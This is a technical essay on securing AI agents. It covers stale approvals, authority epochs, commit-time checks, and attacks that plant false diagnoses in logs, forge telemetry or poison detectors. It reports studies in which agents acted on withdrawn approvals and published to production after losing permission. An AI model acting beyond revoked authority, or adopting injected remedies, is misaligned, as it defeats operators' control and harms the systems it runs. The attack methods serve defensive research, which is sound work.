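A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on conditions changing after approval: Lilienthal and Hong's, and a follow-up showing that the same race is common in ten open-source browser agents. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* from OWASP, which publishes security guidance, includes a failure called workflow authorization drift. In its example, as Shajari describes it, a purchasing agent is authorized to make a series of purchases, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the agent keeps using its earlier token. OWASP recommends authorizing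 each action separately and limiting permissions to one task and a fixed time.

Real products have had this flaw. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faults, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. In one of those five, which closely resembles the basket deployment, OpenClaw ran a queued action after its policy had become stricter. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the fault is in other products.

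It is hard to tell how often agents act on out-of-date approvals, even from their own records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Both are needed to tell afterwards whether an approval was out of date. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording, with every action, the approval's identifier and the number of times the agent has used it.

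#### Whether the model notices

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would check that an approval still held before acting on it. In each of 18 tasks, the system prompt allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received either no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs out of 36 ended in an unauthorized change.

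| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused the other runs.)

The first column makes the models look more careless than they were, since in many of those runs no tool could have revealed the change. But GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of the 14 cases where reading the record again would have shown it. The status tool helped only when a model used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, so the shop should tell its agent when an incident begins. It can't rely on notices alone, because an incident can begin after the agent has sent its last call.

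### Shorter tokens and faster signals

The simplest fix is to shorten the token lifetime, provided the authorization server checks the shop's condition before it issues each token. Five-minute tokens would reduce the 4,650 deletions to 1,650, and one-minute tokens would reduce them to 450.

Very short token lifetimes make a system heavily dependent on the service that issues the tokens. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says the company experimented with them and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". The DynamoDB outage, for example, disrupted AWS's own token service for over an hour. Some machines in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, could not renew their expiring credentials. Automation tried to replace them but could not start new machines, and customers lost access to their data. A team using one-minute tokens could find that its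 agent is unable to roll back a release because the same outage has disrupted the token service.

Event signals let a service reject a token before it expires. Normally, a service checks a token's signature itself and doesn't ask the issuer whether anything has changed, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains for Microsoft's identity system. With event signals, the issuer sends the service a message when something changes.

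The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final standards for these messages in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework specifies how systems deliver them. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines types of event, which receivers are meant to use to reduce access for "human or robotic users", devices, sessions and applications. A further profile, meant to ensure that different companies' products work together, is not final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review.

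Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, which is based on CAEP, covers events such as a disabled account, a changed password or a high user risk score. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced its extension to Azure DevOps, a service for building and deploying code. Previously, a person could keep access to Azure DevOps for up to an hour after an administrator disabled their account.

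Microsoft says an event may not take effect for up to 15 minutes. A change in the user's network address takes effect immediately because the receiving service can detect it directly. A change to an access policy or a group's membership can take up to a day, although some policy changes now take two hours. With these delays and the same 30 seconds for detection, the worst cases for the deleting agent are as follows.

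| Arrangement | Longest delay after detection | Deletions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tokens | 15 minutes | 4,650 |
| 1-minute tokens | 1 minute | 450 |
| Event signal at Microsoft's slowest | 15 minutes | 4,650 |
| Policy or group change at Microsoft's slowest | 1 day | 432,150 |
| Check at every action, as in the shop | 10 seconds | 200 |

The slowest event signals therefore end access no sooner than a 15-minute token would, though Microsoft aims for near real time and most signals should arrive much sooner. Because it sends these signals, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours instead of one. If a signal never arrived, the agent could keep deleting for more than a day. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) accepts the longer lifetime only where applications support the signals.

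The events Microsoft lists all concern users and their accounts, so a failing checkout would not trigger any of them. The shop would have to add its own event. The Shared Signals Framework lets the sender and receiver negotiate event types (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*), so they could add one such as "incident declared".

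### A version number on permissions

Shajari's remedy doesn't depend on a message reaching every place where an old approval might be waiting. The system gives each version of an agent's effective permissions a number, the authority epoch:

epoch after a change = epoch before + 1, if the effective permissions differ

epoch after a change = epoch before, if they are the same

Every approval carries the epoch in which the decision point granted it. When the action is about to run, the enforcement point compares that epoch with the current one and refuses the action if they differ. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, the agent's trading limit shrinks, which starts epoch 42, so the enforcement point refuses the order. The agent may ask again, but the decision point will apply the new limit.

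Under this rule, the shop's deployment service would have refused the basket deployment at 14:22, because the incident had removed two of the agent's permissions and advanced the epoch. An ordinary change in the failure rate, from 0.3% to 0.4%, would not advance it, so approvals don't expire with every new reading. The epoch also reveals an incident that starts and ends while a deployment waits, which a check of the shop's current condition would miss. The permissions return to what they were, but the epoch has gone up twice. Staff may have rolled back the checkout in the meantime, and the waiting release may no longer work with it.

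Shajari tested the rule in the trading prototype. The agent received approval for an action under epoch 1. A change in conditions then reduced its permissions and started epoch 2. The gateway refused the old approval when the test presented it, and the simulated broker received no calls. In a comparison run, the change was irrelevant to the agent's permissions, the epoch stayed the same, and the action went ahead. The test passed the old approval directly to the gateway instead of through a real queue, and it did not cover changes between the gateway's check and the call to the broker.

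Using a single epoch for all of an agent's permissions can invalidate approvals for actions that are still allowed. During the incident, the operations agent is still allowed to roll back a release, but a rollback approved at 14:19 carries the old epoch, so the agent has to request it again, which delays an urgent fix. Shajari mentions separate epochs for each task or resource as a possible extension.

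The epoch can also stay the same when a change affects only one action. Suppose a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer clears one order for $8,000 but later withdraws the clearance. The agent's permissions haven't changed, so neither has the epoch. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it. The UT Austin lecture instead ties each approval to a single action. The approval contains a digital fingerprint of the exact change, works once, and expires after 15 minutes. Just before making the change, the program checks that the conditions the approver saw still hold. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request.

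### Checking and acting in one step

Even a check just before the action leaves a short gap in which conditions can change. To close this gap, the system has to perform the check and the action as one indivisible, or atomic, step. A database can do this by locking the relevant records, reading the shop's status, writing the change and then releasing the lock.

Santos-Grueiro calls the general rule commit-time authorization. When a change becomes permanent, an approval for exactly that change must still be in force, and all of the approval's conditions must still hold. For the shop, one condition would be that no incident is in progress.

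All the requirements have to hold for the same approval. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 allows a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and somebody issues approval 4 for that version and then withdraws it. A careless program might look separately for a live approval, finding number 3, and for an approval that matches the current version, finding number 4. It would then make a change that nobody currently approves. Written out, the correct rule is

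there is an approval *J* such that, for every requirement *i*, *J* meets *i*,

while the careless program tests only that

for every requirement *i*, there is an approval *J* that meets *i*.

Santos-Grueiro proved that a system following the correct rule makes no unauthorized change, as long as every change passes through the check and the policy lists every relevant condition. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Listing every relevant condition is harder for the shop than passing every change through the check. Shajari's system similarly relies on someone having declared every dependency.

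An atomic check is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change, because neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a permit for one exact change that works once and expires quickly. The approval service issues it after checking the approval, and the other service uses it up in the same step as the write. In an experiment comparing reservations with weaker checks, each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs.

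| Check before the write | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn just after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Version of the ticket only | Change made | Change made |
| Both services, one after the other | Change refused | Change made |
| Reservation | Change refused | Change refused |

In the last column, the approval service refused to issue the reservation because the approval was no longer in effect. If somebody withdraws an approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires. A 10-second reservation therefore allows roughly 10 seconds of stale authorization, far less than a token allows.

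The delay is small. The whole process, including several calls between services, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Heavy competition for one record is a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to update the same ticket at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed, because the first write changed the version their approvals depended on.

An agent's work can still be useful after a refusal. In another experiment, agents fixed bugs in real code and then tried to publish the result after losing permission to change production. Without a check on the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 runs, and each run looked like a success because every fix passed its tests. With the atomic check, they never reached production. In 11 of the 12 runs, they published to a separate test environment instead, as their instructions allowed.

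### Actions that leave the organization

None of these checks can bind a company the shop doesn't control. Suppose the refunds agent sends a refund to the card company, and the shop's enforcement point checks the epoch and lets it pass. Half a second later staff declare an incident, and half a second after that the card company accepts the refund. The card company has no access to the shop's epoch, so it can't repeat the check. The shop's check was correct when it ran, but the shop could not make the check and the card company's acceptance happen as a single step.

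Shajari describes several levels of protection that an organization can choose from, depending on how much of the path it controls.

| Where the last check happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| When the agent makes the request | Conditions change while the action waits |
| Just before the call to the provider | Conditions change before the provider accepts |
| When the organization releases the action from its own records | The provider may still accept it after conditions change |
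| At the provider, which compares the epoch itself | Depends on how the provider synchronizes with the organization |
| In the same transaction as the change | Nothing, for changes to the organization's own records |

For most outside services today, the shop can't go beyond the third row. It can cancel or reverse some actions afterwards, but a customer may spend a refund before the shop reverses it. Shajari therefore suggests that the policy specify the protection each kind of action needs. If the available path doesn't provide it, the enforcement point can block the action or send it to a person for approval. The shop might let small refunds go out after an ordinary check and hold large ones for a few minutes, long enough for its monitoring to detect an incident that had already begun.

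## Forged telemetry and spoofed sensors

Even a check made in the same step as the action depends on accurate readings. An attacker who can influence the shop's readings can influence what its agents may do, without stealing a token or editing a policy.

| Aim | Example at the shop | Effect on the operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| False calm | A third of checkouts fail, but the readings show 0.3% | It can still deploy during the outage |
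| False alarm | The checkout works, but the readings show 6% failing | It loses permission to deploy (a permission-denial attack) |
| Misleading content | A log entry gives a false explanation for a fault | It keeps its permissions and uses them to do harm |

Anyone who can use the shop's website can put text into its logs and make requests fail. Hiding real failures is harder and usually requires control of a server, a metrics counter or the place where the shop stores its readings.

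### Text that outsiders write into the logs

In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) distinguish cloud log fields that the provider establishes, such as the network address a request came from, from those that the client supplies, such as a file name or browser description. The provider records the client's fields word for word, so a language model that reads the log also reads whatever an attacker wrote there. Manivannan and Alharthi built an agent that investigates intrusions from such logs, and they acknowledge that their prototype lacks most of the protection this requires.

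Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested how much damage an outsider could do this way in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. Their attacker has no credentials, knows nothing about the system's internals and uses only its public interface. Applications often log a failed request together with the text that caused the failure, so the attacker sends requests containing a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a harmful remedy. The errors can also trigger the agent's investigation. In the tests, monitoring raised an alert after more than 100 web errors in 60 seconds, which an outsider can easily cause.

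The team attacked three test applications from the AIOpsLab benchmark: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They combined these with two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies (adding an untrusted software source, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version and weakening a security setting). They ran each of the 36 configurations five times. On average, the agent adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of runs.

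The rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on the hotel service. On the hotel service, the attacker's text could reach the telemetry only inside web addresses, and the encoding garbled it. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt injection, which tells the model to drop its task and do something else. They ran ten standard versions three times each, though only on the configuration that had looked easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent recognized the text as malicious in about half of those runs. A false diagnosis is harder to recognize because it seems to help with the agent's task.

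An attack counted as successful in these tests if the agent recommended or carried out the harmful remedy, so an engineer who reviews the agent's proposals could still stop some of the attacks. But the agents often expanded the false diagnosis with details the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software, and an engineer who checked those details would find them correct.

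Filters didn't help much either. Two products that look for prompt injection missed every planted text, and a third caught 15%.

### How newer models respond

Pasquini and colleagues measured their 90% success rate on GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025), so it describes older models. The attack already worked less often on GPT-4.1 (84%) than on GPT-4o (96%).

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, May 2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o-mini, which read security logs and had to label each event, summarize it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, and used 120 malicious log entries for each of the 48 combinations. They counted an attack as successful if, for example, the model called a malicious event harmless, left the attack out of its summary or advised doing nothing. The average success rate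 was 26.6% without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence.

Those averages combine attacks that failed completely with others that nearly always worked. Commands to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious event labelled harmless. Text written to look like a note from the security team got one labelled harmless 68% of the time without defences. Fake formatting, which made the log seem to end with a harmless verdict, corrupted 96% of summaries without defences and 38% with the strongest defences.

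*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs containing planted commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran. Each model read 32 malicious texts five times under each set of instructions.

| Model | Issued the planted command when told it could fix problems | Issued it when told not to run any fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
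| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it issued a different command that Shah classed as dangerous. It issued no such commands when the logs contained no attack, so the planted text probably still influenced it. Microsoft's filter flagged one of the 32 texts and Google's flagged none, although both flagged the same texts when they appeared outside a log.

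The newest measurement is *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026), which simulated a large company's systems, based on Google's published descriptions of its own, and had Gemini 4 decide which security alerts to close. Fixed instructions planted in the logs did not make it close any case. Canale then had another model write cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorized the activity, and revise them after seeing each verdict. Without any planted text, Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 attack cases. The first cover story got it to close 17% of the other 24, and the revised stories did not get it to close any more.

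A fixed rule reduced that to 8% by letting the model close an alert only if it reported confidence of at least 0.9 and the alert's calculated risk was below 0.9. A fuller design also improved the analysis of alerts beforehand, and it sent 102 of the 127 detected attacks to human analysts whatever the model concluded. Under this design, the cover stories hid none of the seven attacks they targeted. However, seven is a small sample, and in three further simulations Gemini 4 missed four attacks even though nobody was trying to mislead it.

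Current models seem much better at rejecting crude commands than believable stories. Pandey and Bhujang and Canale studied models that judge events, so their attacks work by making a real incident look harmless. If the shop let a model decide from the logs whether an incident was under way, an attacker could keep deployments open with text alone. The decision point should therefore apply fixed rules to measured values. A model could still be allowed to raise an alarm but not cancel one, although planted text might then cause false alarms.

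### Masking what users wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. It works in three steps:

1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a unique marker through every input of the application that they can find.
2. The defender searches the telemetry for the marker, which shows where outsiders' text can appear, and makes a template for each kind of entry.
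3. Once the agent is running, the software replaces the text in those places with labels such as "username 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that two errors involve the same user.

The team repeated their attacks with the defence in place, and none succeeded. Unlike a filter, the defence doesn't have to classify text as malicious or benign. Engineers can still read the original logs.

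Masking had little effect on the agent's ordinary work. An agent using GPT-4.1 solved 18 of 36 benchmark runs without masking and 17 with it. But those runs involved only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and neither depends on what customers type. If the shop's checkout crashed whenever a customer's name contained an accent, the masked log would hide the name, which would be the best clue to the cause.

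The defence fails wherever the defender has missed an input or the telemetry has too little structure for a template. It also covers only telemetry, so an attacker who can tamper with the agent's tools can mislead the agent through them instead.

Masking also doesn't change the number of errors. Suppose a company turned the tests' alert rule into a permission rule, so that agents lost permission to deploy after more than 100 web errors in 60 seconds. An outsider could still trigger the rule by causing 101 errors in that time, even if the software masked every word the outsider wrote. This is an inference, since Pasquini and colleagues did not test a permission rule.

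### Permission-denial attacks

The shop's own rule uses a failure rate instead of a count, with thresholds of 5% to withdraw permission to deploy and 2% to restore it. To see how hard this rule is to trigger on purpose, suppose the shop averages the rate over ten minutes. It handles about 250 checkout attempts in that time, of which 0.75 fail on an ordinary day. If an attacker adds *n* attempts that are sure to fail, the rate becomes

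(0.75 + *n*) / (250 + *n*).

With *n* = 13, the failure rate is 5.2%, so 13 failed checkouts are enough to stop the agent from deploying. With *n* = 5, it is 2.3%, so five more failures every ten minutes keep the permission from coming back. Because of hysteresis, sustaining the attack therefore takes fewer failed checkouts than starting it. At night, when the shop has fewer customers, the attacker would need even fewer.

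The checkouts in this attack did fail, and the shop counted them correctly, so nothing was forged. The shop could leave out failures that a customer can cause at will, such as declined cards, but a real fault at the card company might also appear as declined cards. It could instead count each customer only once, so that the attacker would need 13 accounts.

Load is different, because an attacker who sends enough traffic to push it above 80% really has overloaded the servers. Deploying at 86% load is risky whoever sent the traffic, so the restriction is right. But the attacker still chooses when the agent loses its permissions, perhaps just before an urgent security fix.

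Shajari calls these authority-denial attacks and points out that they can also cancel waiting work, because the authority epoch advances each time an agent's permissions shrink. An attacker who repeatedly triggers the rule can keep making the agent ask again.

Ignoring bad readings isn't the answer, as Shajari says, because some of them are real. Shajari suggests treating a confirmed failure of a cryptographic check differently from an ambiguous sign of trouble, and proposes several remedies for the ambiguous cases. Shajari has not tested any of them against an attacker. At the shop, they might work like this:

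- **Corroboration:** the shop looks for other evidence before it withdraws a permission.
- **Narrower scope:** failing checkouts block deployments to the checkout but not to the basket.
- **Escalation thresholds:** a failure rate of 5% alerts an engineer, and only a higher one withdraws the permission.
- **Hysteresis:** permissions change less often, so fewer waiting approvals lapse.
- **Audited recovery:** an engineer can restore the permission early, and the shop records who did so and why.

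Narrower scope and audited recovery look the most useful, since they limit what the attacker gains even when the false alarm works. The drawback of the higher threshold is that the agent can keep deploying while a real fault stays below it.

An attacker can also combine a false alarm with misleading text. During an incident, the shop's agent may roll back a release without approval. An outsider could try to cause enough failures for staff to declare an incident, and plant text that blames the latest security update. The agent's permissions and the permission ceiling would both allow it to roll back that update. Pasquini and colleagues found that downgrading a program to a vulnerable version was the easiest remedy to get an agent to adopt, with a 93% success rate. The shop could prevent this attack by limiting rollbacks to a list of safe versions.

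### Hiding an outage from a consistency check

Making an outage look like normal operation is harder from outside the system. An attacker can add failed checkouts but can't remove those of real customers. Diluting the failure rate with extra checkouts would not work well during the outage either, since about a third of those would probably fail too. The attacker therefore needs to alter the readings directly.

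One defence is to measure the same thing in several places and check that the readings agree. Power grids have long worked this way, and Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can defeat it. A control centre works out the condition of its grid from many meters whose readings overlap. In the simplified model that they studied,

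*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the true state of the grid, *H* is a table of numbers describing how each reading depends on the state, and *e* is the meters' random error. The control centre's best estimate of the state is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*,

where *W* gives more weight to more accurate meters. The centre then calculates what the meters should have shown if the estimate were right, which is *Hx̂*, and subtracts that from what they did show. The size of the difference, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, is called the residual. If it exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

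Now suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by some amount *c*, and adds *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

because (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*WH* cancels out and leaves *c*. The new difference is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

exactly what it was before. The estimate has moved by *c* and the residual has not changed at all, so no threshold can catch the attack.

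The shop could run the same check on its checkout failures. Suppose its servers are split into two groups, A and B, that each count their own failures, and a gateway in front of them counts the total. The counts from A and B should add up to the gateway's count, apart from small errors. The table shows one hour of the outage, with about 500 failures in 1,500 attempts, and gives the three counters equal weight.

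| Readings | Group A | Group B | Gateway | Estimated total | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 300 | 200 | 503 | 502 | 1.7 |
| Attacker changes the gateway only | 300 | 200 | 5 | 170 | 286 |
| Attacker changes all three to match | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.7 |

Changing only one counter produces a large residual, but if the attacker subtracts 299 from group A, 199 from group B and 498, the sum of the two, from the gateway, the readings agree as well as the honest ones did. The estimated failure rate is then 4 in 1,500, or about 0.3%, and the agent is allowed to deploy.

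In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could usually set one chosen part of the estimate to a false value by changing 10 meters. They also describe serious obstacles. The attacker has to tamper with meters in protected places and know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and which power companies guard closely. The simplified model is also less accurate for large grids.

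These obstacles would probably be smaller at the shop. Failure counts simply add up, so an intruder could work out *H* from a diagram of the system. Liu and colleagues also note that people usually take part in control-room decisions, and experienced operators may notice something is wrong. An automated decision point has no operator to notice.

The same mathematics shows that the shop should give the strongest protection to the reading its permission rule uses, which here is the total from the gateway's counter. If the attacker can't change that counter, any failures removed from group A's count have to reappear in group B's, so the attacker can misrepresent where failures happen but not how many there are. If the shop protected only group A's counter, the attacker could hide all of group B's failures.

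### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can show whether somebody has changed a reading since the server recorded it. In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) designed a telemetry system for AI agents that uses these signatures. Each server groups its records into batches, numbers them in order and signs each batch with a secret key. Each batch also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so changing or removing an old batch breaks the chain. The collector checks the numbering, signature and fingerprint before storing a batch. It also keeps a separate signed note of the latest batch, because an intruder could otherwise delete the most recent records and leave a shorter chain that still looked valid.

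These records also show a decision point whether they are complete, cut short, altered or missing a part. Without that information, "no failures recorded" could mean that the checkout is healthy or that its counter has stopped reporting. Numbering the records also exposes a replay, in which an attacker resends yesterday's healthy readings during today's outage.

The system detected all 500 changes that He and Yu made to stored records. It also keeps free text separate from measured values, and none of 50 prompt injections succeeded in any version they tested. With only 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The detection of altered records is more certain because it relies on standard cryptography.

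A valid signature proves which key signed a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reading was true. He and Yu's guarantee does not cover compromised servers, stolen keys or events that the application never reported. An intruder who controls both server groups and the gateway could have them sign the false counts of 1, 1 and 5. Those readings would pass both the signature and consistency checks.

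| Attack | Does masking users' text stop it? | Do signatures stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a false diagnosis in an error message | Yes, in every repeated test | No, because the server signs the text it received |
| Making checkouts fail on purpose | No | No, because the failures are real |
| Changing readings in storage or on the way there | No | Yes |
| Reporting false readings from a captured server | No | No |

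Captured servers are the hardest of these to deal with. A second source of readings helps only if the same intruder can't capture it too, and Shajari warns that sources which look separate may share infrastructure, administrators or data. If the shop's three counters run on machines with the same administrator password, an intruder who steals it can falsify all three. The shop could compare its total with the card company's record of completed payments, which an intruder in the shop's systems can't edit.

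The same reasoning applies to the shop's agents. If the operations agent has permission to change the program that counts checkout failures, anyone who takes control of the agent can lift its restrictions by changing the count. The shop should leave that program out of the agent's permission ceiling.

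## Metrics that change once permissions depend on them

Once permissions depend on a reading, people and agents behave differently, so even a genuine reading can become a poor guide to the shop's condition. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before the shop had its deployment rule, nobody had much reason to care whether 4.9% or 5.1% of checkouts were failing, but now the difference determines whether the operations agent can deploy.

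### Staying just under the limit

The agent keeps its permission to deploy for as long as the failure rate stays at 4.9%. The shop gets about 1,500 checkout attempts an hour, so this rate means 69 more failures an hour than on an ordinary day, which would use up its error budget in about 29 hours.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the agent releases new features until it loses permission, repairs the checkout just enough to regain it, and then starts releasing features again. The failure rate will be between 2% and 5% much of the time, although 0.3% used to be normal.

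A cumulative-sum detector notices such problems sooner because it adds up small deviations. At each step *k*, it takes the difference *r*(*k*) between the expected reading and the actual one, and updates a running total *S*, which starts at zero:

*S*(*k* + 1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *d*)

The constant *d* is an allowance for ordinary variation. When *S* exceeds a limit, the detector raises an alarm and starts again from zero.

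Suppose the shop takes a reading every ten minutes, expects 0.3% of checkouts to fail, and sets *d* at 1 percentage point and the limit at 5 points. The table shows what happens if the failure rate stays constant.

| Failure rate | Deviation, in points | Simple 5% threshold | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1.0 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 2.3% | 2.0 | No alarm | Alarm after 60 minutes |
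| 4.8% | 4.5 | No alarm | Alarm after 20 minutes |
| 33% | 32.7 | Alarm at the first reading | Alarm at the first reading |

The detector never raises an alarm at 1.3%. If |*r*(*k*)| is no larger than *d*, then |*r*(*k*)| − *d* is zero or negative, so *S* can't increase. Because *S* starts at zero, it stays there, however long the deviation lasts. The shop could lower *d*, but ordinary variation would then build up and cause false alarms. Even so, with a steady deviation of 1 point, the shop loses 15 checkouts an hour instead of 69.

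*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) measures how much harm an attacker can do while staying undetected. The attacker knows the detector and its limits and always stays within them, so a detection rate would always be zero. The paper instead compares the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause in a given time with the average time between false alarms. An attacker facing a simple threshold can deviate by the full threshold at every step, while one facing a cumulative sum can use up the limit once and then deviate by only *d* at each step.

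They tested this on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one part of the plant, the attacker falsified a tank's level sensor so that water kept flowing in. A simple threshold prevented an overflow only if it was low enough to cause many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented an overflow while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. In another part, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment. With the best model of the plant, this took more than five minutes, compared with less than three with the other two, but no model could prevent it indefinitely.

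These attackers forged readings, whereas the shop's agent would affect real failures, which makes it harder to stay just under the limit. Urbina and colleagues found that equipment was harder to attack undetected than sensors, because an attacker can choose a false reading exactly but can't fully predict how a real system will respond. The agent can't make exactly 1.3% of checkouts fail either. If the underlying rate were 1.3%, chance would push some readings higher, and *S* would eventually reach the limit.

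### When the limit follows the readings

Many detectors learn what is normal from recent data and retrain at regular intervals. Staff then don't have to choose a limit by hand, but a problem the detector misses becomes part of its baseline for normal the next time it retrains.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, exploited this on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 connection points. The data included readings from 54 links every five minutes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few patterns that account for most of the variation across the links. It treated traffic that fitted four such patterns as normal, and raised an alarm when too much traffic didn't fit them.

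The attacker planned to flood one route with traffic. In the week before, while the detector was collecting training data, the attacker added irregular bursts of traffic to that route, so the detector learned that large swings there were normal. The detector missed about 4% of floods when trained on clean data, and 24% when trained on data in which the bursts had raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later account of this research, gives a rise from 3.67% to 28% for the same amount of extra traffic.

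The attacker did better by starting small and adding a little more each week, which the researchers named the Boiling Frog method. With traffic growing by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. Huang and colleagues removed every anomaly the detector found before retraining it, but the detector compared each week's data with a baseline that the attacker had already shifted.

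The shop could have this problem without an attacker. Suppose it withdraws permission to deploy when the failure rate exceeds three times the previous week's average. If each of the agent's releases adds a few failures and the rate doubles every week, the rate never crosses that threshold and the agent keeps its permission.

| Week | Failure rate | Limit, three times the previous week's rate |
|---|---|---|
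| 0 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 14.4% |

By week 5, nearly one in ten checkouts fails, and the agent can still deploy. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both kinds of problem among the threats to monitor, with telemetry tampering under data poisoning and feedback loops under model drift.

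One defence is to make the detector less sensitive to extreme values. Huang and colleagues describe a detector called Antidote, which uses a form of PCA based on the median deviation instead of the variance, and substantially reduces the effect of poisoning. Another defence is to keep all the old data. For a simpler type of detector, they found that the amount of data an attacker must control then grows exponentially with how far they want to move the baseline. But the detector also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes, such as a growing number of customers.

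The shop has an easier option, because a failed checkout is bad no matter how common failures become. It can keep its fixed 5% limit alongside the learned one and withdraw the permission when the rate exceeds either. In the table, the fixed limit would stop deployments early in week 5.

### Acting before a halt

Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, which suspend permission to trade when a share index falls by a set percentage. The halt is meant to give investors time to think, but Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports criticism that nervous investors may rush to sell before it takes effect.

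China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 major shares would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describe what happened next in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. After trading resumed, the index took seven minutes to reach the 7% limit. On 7 January the index reached both limits again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule indefinitely that day.

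Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain how a halt can make itself more likely. It has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast dividends will grow:

1. The more optimistic group borrows money to buy extra shares.
2. During a halt nobody can sell, so an investor with borrowed money could lose more than they own.
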